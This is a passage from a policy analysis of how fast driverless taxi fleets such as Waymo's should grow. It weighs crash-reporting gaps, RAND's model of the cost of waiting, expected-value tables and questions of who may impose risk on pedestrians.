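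The requirements for returning to freeways should depend on the size of the fleet. Suppose the repaired software passes tests at 300 unfamiliar closures without entering a closed lane, which supports a failure rate below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a full fleet that meets 1,000 closed lanes a week would enter ten of them, while 20 taxis that together meet ten a week would enter about one every ten weeks. The tests could justify a return with 20 taxis, but not with the full fleet. The company could expand the service as it records more closures without an entry, and stop it again after the first entry.

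### What crash reports capture and omit

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo submitted under NHTSA's crash-reporting order in February 2026, after one of its taxis collided with a car while changing lanes on an Arizona freeway. The report gives the time, weather and software version, and records that no driver was present, the taxi needed towing, no airbags deployed, and the taxi was within its operational design domain. Researchers can use such fields to count crashes by road type and severity. The fields do not include an object list or the time of first detection, so an outsider cannot use them to determine whether perception failed.

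The data are also only as reliable as the companies' reports. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit into whether reports under the order were complete and on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

The larger gap concerns failures that do not cause a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph hit a child who had run out from between cars in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and two federal agencies opened investigations. By contrast, an entry into a work zone may put more people at risk, but if the vehicle hits nothing, outsiders learn of it only from chance observers or the company. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation after a media report, and the event on Interstate 280 became known through a widely shared video. Recall filings contain more detail, but a company writes one only after deciding that a defect exists. In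 the school-bus case, the company made that decision ten weeks after the first known event.

Regulators could require companies to report near misses as well as crashes. But a near miss has no obvious definition, and a company with sensitive monitoring would report more of them and look worse than a careless one. Some failures are easier to define, such as entering a closed lane or passing a school bus with its stop arm out. A rule could begin with these and require companies to report how often their vehicles encountered each situation, along with how often they failed.

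The company could not count encounters from its object lists alone, because a taxi that fails to detect a closure does not record it. However, road authorities know where and when they close lanes, and the taxis record their own positions. A regulator could compare these records to find cases where a taxi entered a planned closure that its software never recognised. Emergency closures would still need another source, such as police records.

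## Whether deployment should be slow

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in 2026 and now has more than 100 driverless taxis there. In September, one drove through a pedestrian-only farmers market while vendors were setting up, and days later another tried to drive through a construction zone. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) quotes Chad Clifford, a Democratic state representative who wants a clear way to ticket driverless cars: "we're not giving deference to a machine driving over humans driving". Waymo plans to add more taxis gradually. Engineers and legislators disagree about how fast a fleet like this should grow and what evidence should be used to decide.

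### Reasons to grow slowly

Koopman makes the engineering argument for slow deployment. More vehicles in more cities meet more edge cases, and a small fleet does less harm before the company notices a fault and reacts. A small fleet's clean record may also be luck, and as he puts it, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." He accepts that fixing faults as they appeared was perhaps enough at first, as it was in early aviation, but aviation did not reach its present safety by waiting for crashes. He wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, and to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before their fleets face one.

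Shared software is a second reason to deploy slowly. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but taxis running the same release can all make the same mistake at once. Driverless cars froze during a power outage in San Francisco, and *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) also mentions traffic jams on 4 July. Traffic can get around one stalled taxi, but fifty may block the detours too, so the harm can grow faster than the fleet. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Shared software also means that one good repair can correct every car within days, but someone has to find the fault first, and Waymo's repeated recalls show that the first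 repair may not be enough.

The third argument concerns consent. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian on the same street has not agreed to the risk and can hardly avoid it. When Waymo had driven about 100 million miles, the magazine The Argument asked people whether their city or town should allow or ban self-driving cars. *Please let the robots have this one* reports that 28% wanted to allow them and 41% wanted a ban. Nobody can ask every pedestrian, so in practice consent means that a public body with authority over the streets has agreed on their behalf. In California, two state agencies make that decision instead of the cities, which may help explain why San Francisco took its complaints to the federal government.

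Finally, one grave crash could set back a useful technology. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. This only partly supports the argument. California's regulators had also concluded that Cruise was less than truthful about the crash, so the crash alone does not explain the closure. Waymo kept expanding and now has 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News, so a bad crash seems more likely to ruin one company than the whole industry.

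### The case for speed

People keep dying on the roads while a safer technology is delayed. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that about 108 people died on US roads each day in 2024, and it compares automated driving with airbags. Early airbags endangered some occupants, and one estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbags up to the start of 2009. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. If regulators had insisted on harmless airbags from the start, many of the people airbags saved would have died. The comparison works well for passengers, who accept the risk along with the benefit. It is weaker for pedestrians, because a driverless taxi, unlike an airbag, can endanger people outside the car.

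The Senate Commerce Committee heard similar arguments on 4 February 2026. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, supports automated cars because they cannot drive drunk or distracted, according to Medill on the Hill (2026). In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*, he blamed outdated regulations for holding back lifesaving technology. Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, told the senators that automated driving would bring the next big reduction from 40,000 deaths a year, according to WRTV's *Tesla, Waymo executives defend safety of self-driving technology in Senate hearing*. Waymo's Mauricio Peña claimed in written testimony that its vehicles have ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026). Both companies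 would profit from faster expansion, but Peña was describing a measured record rather than making a forecast, as Moravy was.

Driverless cars also have benefits besides preventing crashes. Cruz and Clifford both point out that a passenger riding alone can't be harassed by a driver. Cruz also expects people with disabilities to gain independence. Clifford is less sure, because blind passengers would have no driver to tell them where the car is, and wheelchair users would have no driver to help with loading.

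The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that society, which normally asks people to justify taking risks, must here ask them to justify caution too, because an agency that delays a good system also causes deaths, even though the victims can't be identified.

### RAND's model of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how waiting to deploy automated vehicles would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that allows the vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model estimates deaths in each year with and without automation, based on its users' assumptions about the growth of traffic, the safety of conventional cars, how fast automated vehicles spread and improve, and whether older ones can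 be upgraded. Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) that these estimates are not predictions.

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 such futures. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths than early introduction, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early introduction saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

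| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until 80% of miles are automated | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first example, the vehicles become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. A much simpler calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that 37,000 people a year would die without automation, and that adoption and safety both rise in a straight line. The lives saved in a year are then

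37,000 × automated share of miles × safety advantage.

By this calculation, early introduction saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late introduction saves about 400,000, almost the same ratio as RAND's. Only about 53,000 of the 780,000 come in the first 15 years. Most of the difference comes from the head start in adoption, because by 2040 automated vehicles drive 40% of miles with early introduction and none with late introduction.

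In this calculation, the argument for early introduction depends on the vehicles improving after release, while their safety at introduction matters little. If they started out 10% worse than human drivers but still became 90% better by 2035, the total number of lives saved would fall by less than 6,000. If they stayed 10% better than human drivers, they would save only about 89,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than waiting would.

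Kalra and Groves expect automated vehicles to improve faster if they are widely deployed, because machine learning needs experience of many roads and kinds of weather, and widespread use would provide it faster than small test fleets. They consider rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Waymo's record is evidence against this. All its driverless miles to June 2026 amount to less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in one year, yet it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, Waymo has passed RAND's 75% mark for injuries without widespread deployment, though only on surface streets in its own cities, and after many years and hundreds of millions of miles.

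More exposure also doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right thing. Koopman cites a Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's taxis to stop for school buses. Supervised fleets can collect the same sensor data while someone is ready to brake, although they can't show how well the service works without a driver.

The death estimates also leave out a public backlash, which Kalra warned could halt the industry. In RAND's two examples, if early introduction carried some chance of a permanent ban and late introduction carried none, that chance would have to exceed 1 − 580,000 / 1,100,000, or 47%, before waiting saved more lives on average. Kalra thought the right safety threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when the report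 came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

### What a year's delay costs

An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Suppose automated cars drove 1% of all miles, in average conditions. With human drivers, about 366 people a year would die on those miles. If the automated cars were 20% safer or 20% more dangerous than human drivers, that number would fall or rise by about 73.

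The decision has to come before anyone knows which is true. If p is the probability that the cars are 20% safer, and otherwise they are 20% more dangerous, the expected number of lives saved each year is

73p − 73(1 − p) = 73(2p − 1).

At 50% this is zero, and at 80% it is 44. If this calculation were the only consideration, delay would be a mistake whenever p is above 50%, but the developer can also learn from a delay. The next table covers ten years and assumes that the developer knows after one year whether the cars are safer, and then keeps or withdraws them.

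| Probability that the cars are safer | Deploy now and never check | Wait a year, then decide | Deploy now, decide after a year | Start with a tenth, decide after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −293 | 198 | 169 | 195 |
| 50% | 0 | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| 80% | 440 | 528 | 572 | 532 |
| 95% | 660 | 627 | 693 | 633 |

If p is 80%, waiting a year is better than deploying without ever checking, because it avoids nine years with a bad system. Deploying at once and checking is better still, provided the developer would withdraw the cars if the system proved bad. Waiting makes sense only if p is below 50%, or if the developer would learn something by waiting that it would not learn from a year of driving. At 80%, starting with a tenth of the fleet reduces the expected number of lives saved by about 40, but it also reduces the worst case in the first year from 73 extra deaths to 7.

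A year is a realistic period for answering some questions but far too short for others. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, if automated vehicles' true death rate is 20% lower than human drivers', it takes about 11 billion miles to show that it is lower. Showing the same advantage for injuries takes 161 million miles. Cars driving 1% of US miles would cover the 11 billion in four months. Cars driving 0.1% would need more than three years for deaths but less than three weeks for injuries. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in autumn 2025, it would take about a century to show a lower death rate and about a year and a half to show a lower injury rate.

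The table also treats the good and bad cases as equally large. Automated cars can prevent at most 366 deaths, but there is no such limit on how many they can cause. If the bad outcome, which has a 20% chance, is that the cars are three times as deadly, deploying the full fleet for the first year saves an expected 440 lives over ten years, while starting with a tenth of it saves 519. Monitoring would reveal a fault within weeks if it affected every mile, but one that appears only in the first heavy snow could do much of its harm before anyone reacted.

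All these figures are for a fleet far larger than today's. One percent of US driving is about 33 billion miles a year, over 120 times the total that Waymo has driven without a human driver. In autumn 2025, Waymo was driving at a pace of roughly 100 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about one death at the national rate, so pausing a fleet of that size for a year would lead to about one extra death at most. It would also lead to about 300 more injury crashes, judging by Waymo's own figures.

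A delay does far more harm if it pushes back the whole spread of the technology. In the simple version of RAND's early scenario, moving everything back by one year removes a year of full adoption, which would have saved about 27,000 lives by 2070 (37,000 × 80% × 90%). A pause causes less of this loss if growth catches up afterwards. If factories, charging sites and maps already limit expansion, a company can keep working on them during a three-month pause and lose little time.

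### An advantage has to be measured first

RAND's model assumes a known safety advantage, but Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. There is now good evidence that Waymo has an advantage on injuries, but only for its service in particular cities. Waymo's crash record on city streets cannot justify a competitor's launch or show that Waymo's own cars can handle freeway work zones.

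Two senators asked NHTSA in June 2026 to examine the crash statistics Tesla publishes for Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). Safety comparisons also depend on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Koopman (2024) notes that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old, and that death rates per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between US states. A system could be 20% safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most of the people whose driving it replaces.

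Supporters of fast deployment can reply that measuring safety requires deployment, so a demand for proof beforehand may never be met. Scanlon and colleagues describe an unavoidable pause after deployment while miles accumulate and researchers analyse them. The need to deploy before measuring is a reason to start, but with a fleet whose failures people can tolerate during that pause. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* suggests judging the vehicles by how often they fail, how quickly the company fixes the fault, and how the failure rate compares with that of human drivers. The speed of the fix should count heavily when a company asks to expand, because it determines how long a larger fleet would keep repeating the next mistake.

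### Growing quickly through gates

Staged deployment need not be slow. If Waymo's 100 taxis in Denver tripled in number every three months, with a gate before each increase, there would be 8,100 after a year, and the company would have had three months at each size to look for problems. A larger fleet also collects the required miles sooner, so a good system can pass the later gates quickly. However, a larger fleet does not speed up every criterion. For example, the company would still have to wait for winter to test its service in Denver's winter conditions.

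The pace can also differ by road and weather. Waymo currently keeps its driverless taxis off freeways but still carries passengers on city streets, so a problem on freeways has not stopped it from saving lives in the city. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock argue in a passage quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that regulations should be designed from the outset to evolve with the technology.

Gates can also become too strict. Officials may keep adding requirements, because the public blames them for a crash they allowed but rarely for lives they failed to save. Setting the criteria in advance restrains officials as well as the company. An agency could commit to a decision date and publish its estimate of the harm caused by waiting, so that it has to justify its caution with numbers too.

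### Who may impose a risk on whom

Much of this dispute is over questions of fact that better data could settle: whether a system is safer than human drivers, how fast it improves after release, and whether a pause slows later growth. People who put p at 95% will recommend different things from those who put it at 50%, even if both groups care equally about saving lives.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a technology that reduces deaths overall but increases those of cyclists. Suppose that, of the 366 people who would die on 1% of US miles, 300 are in vehicles and 66 are walking or cycling. An automated fleet that reduced deaths in vehicles to 200 but raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 93 would save 73 lives in total, the same as the 20% advantage above, but 27 more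 pedestrians and cyclists would die, most of whom gained nothing from the service. Someone who counts only total deaths would accept this, but someone who thinks a company may not make its passengers safer by putting strangers at greater risk would not. Waymo reports large reductions in pedestrian crashes too, so its own data show no sign of this transfer, but a regulator should ask every developer for separate figures for people inside and outside vehicles.

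Koopman lists six things that safety requires beyond a better average, including avoiding such transfers and avoiding negligent driving. A human driver with a clean record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and Clifford wants the same for Waymo. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the Senate committee, "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers" (Madden, 2026, *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*). On this view, lives saved elsewhere do not excuse a company that knowingly keeps driving with a dangerous fault.

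Consent is harder to apply, because human drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission either. Delaying automated vehicles also leaves pedestrians exposed to drunk and distracted drivers for longer. However, society has long-established ways of licensing, insuring and punishing human drivers, and is still working these out for companies that deploy automated vehicles. Many people also think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. They could reasonably demand that automated vehicles be considerably safer than human drivers before accepting a new source of risk, even knowing that more people would die in the meantime.

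*How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023) says the most important ethical issue is who decides that a vehicle is safe enough, and on what data. Senators from both parties agreed in February that Congress should set national rules, but it has not yet done so. Only about half of the states have their own rules for driverless cars. In the others, the company that wants to expand largely decides whether its vehicles are safe enough.
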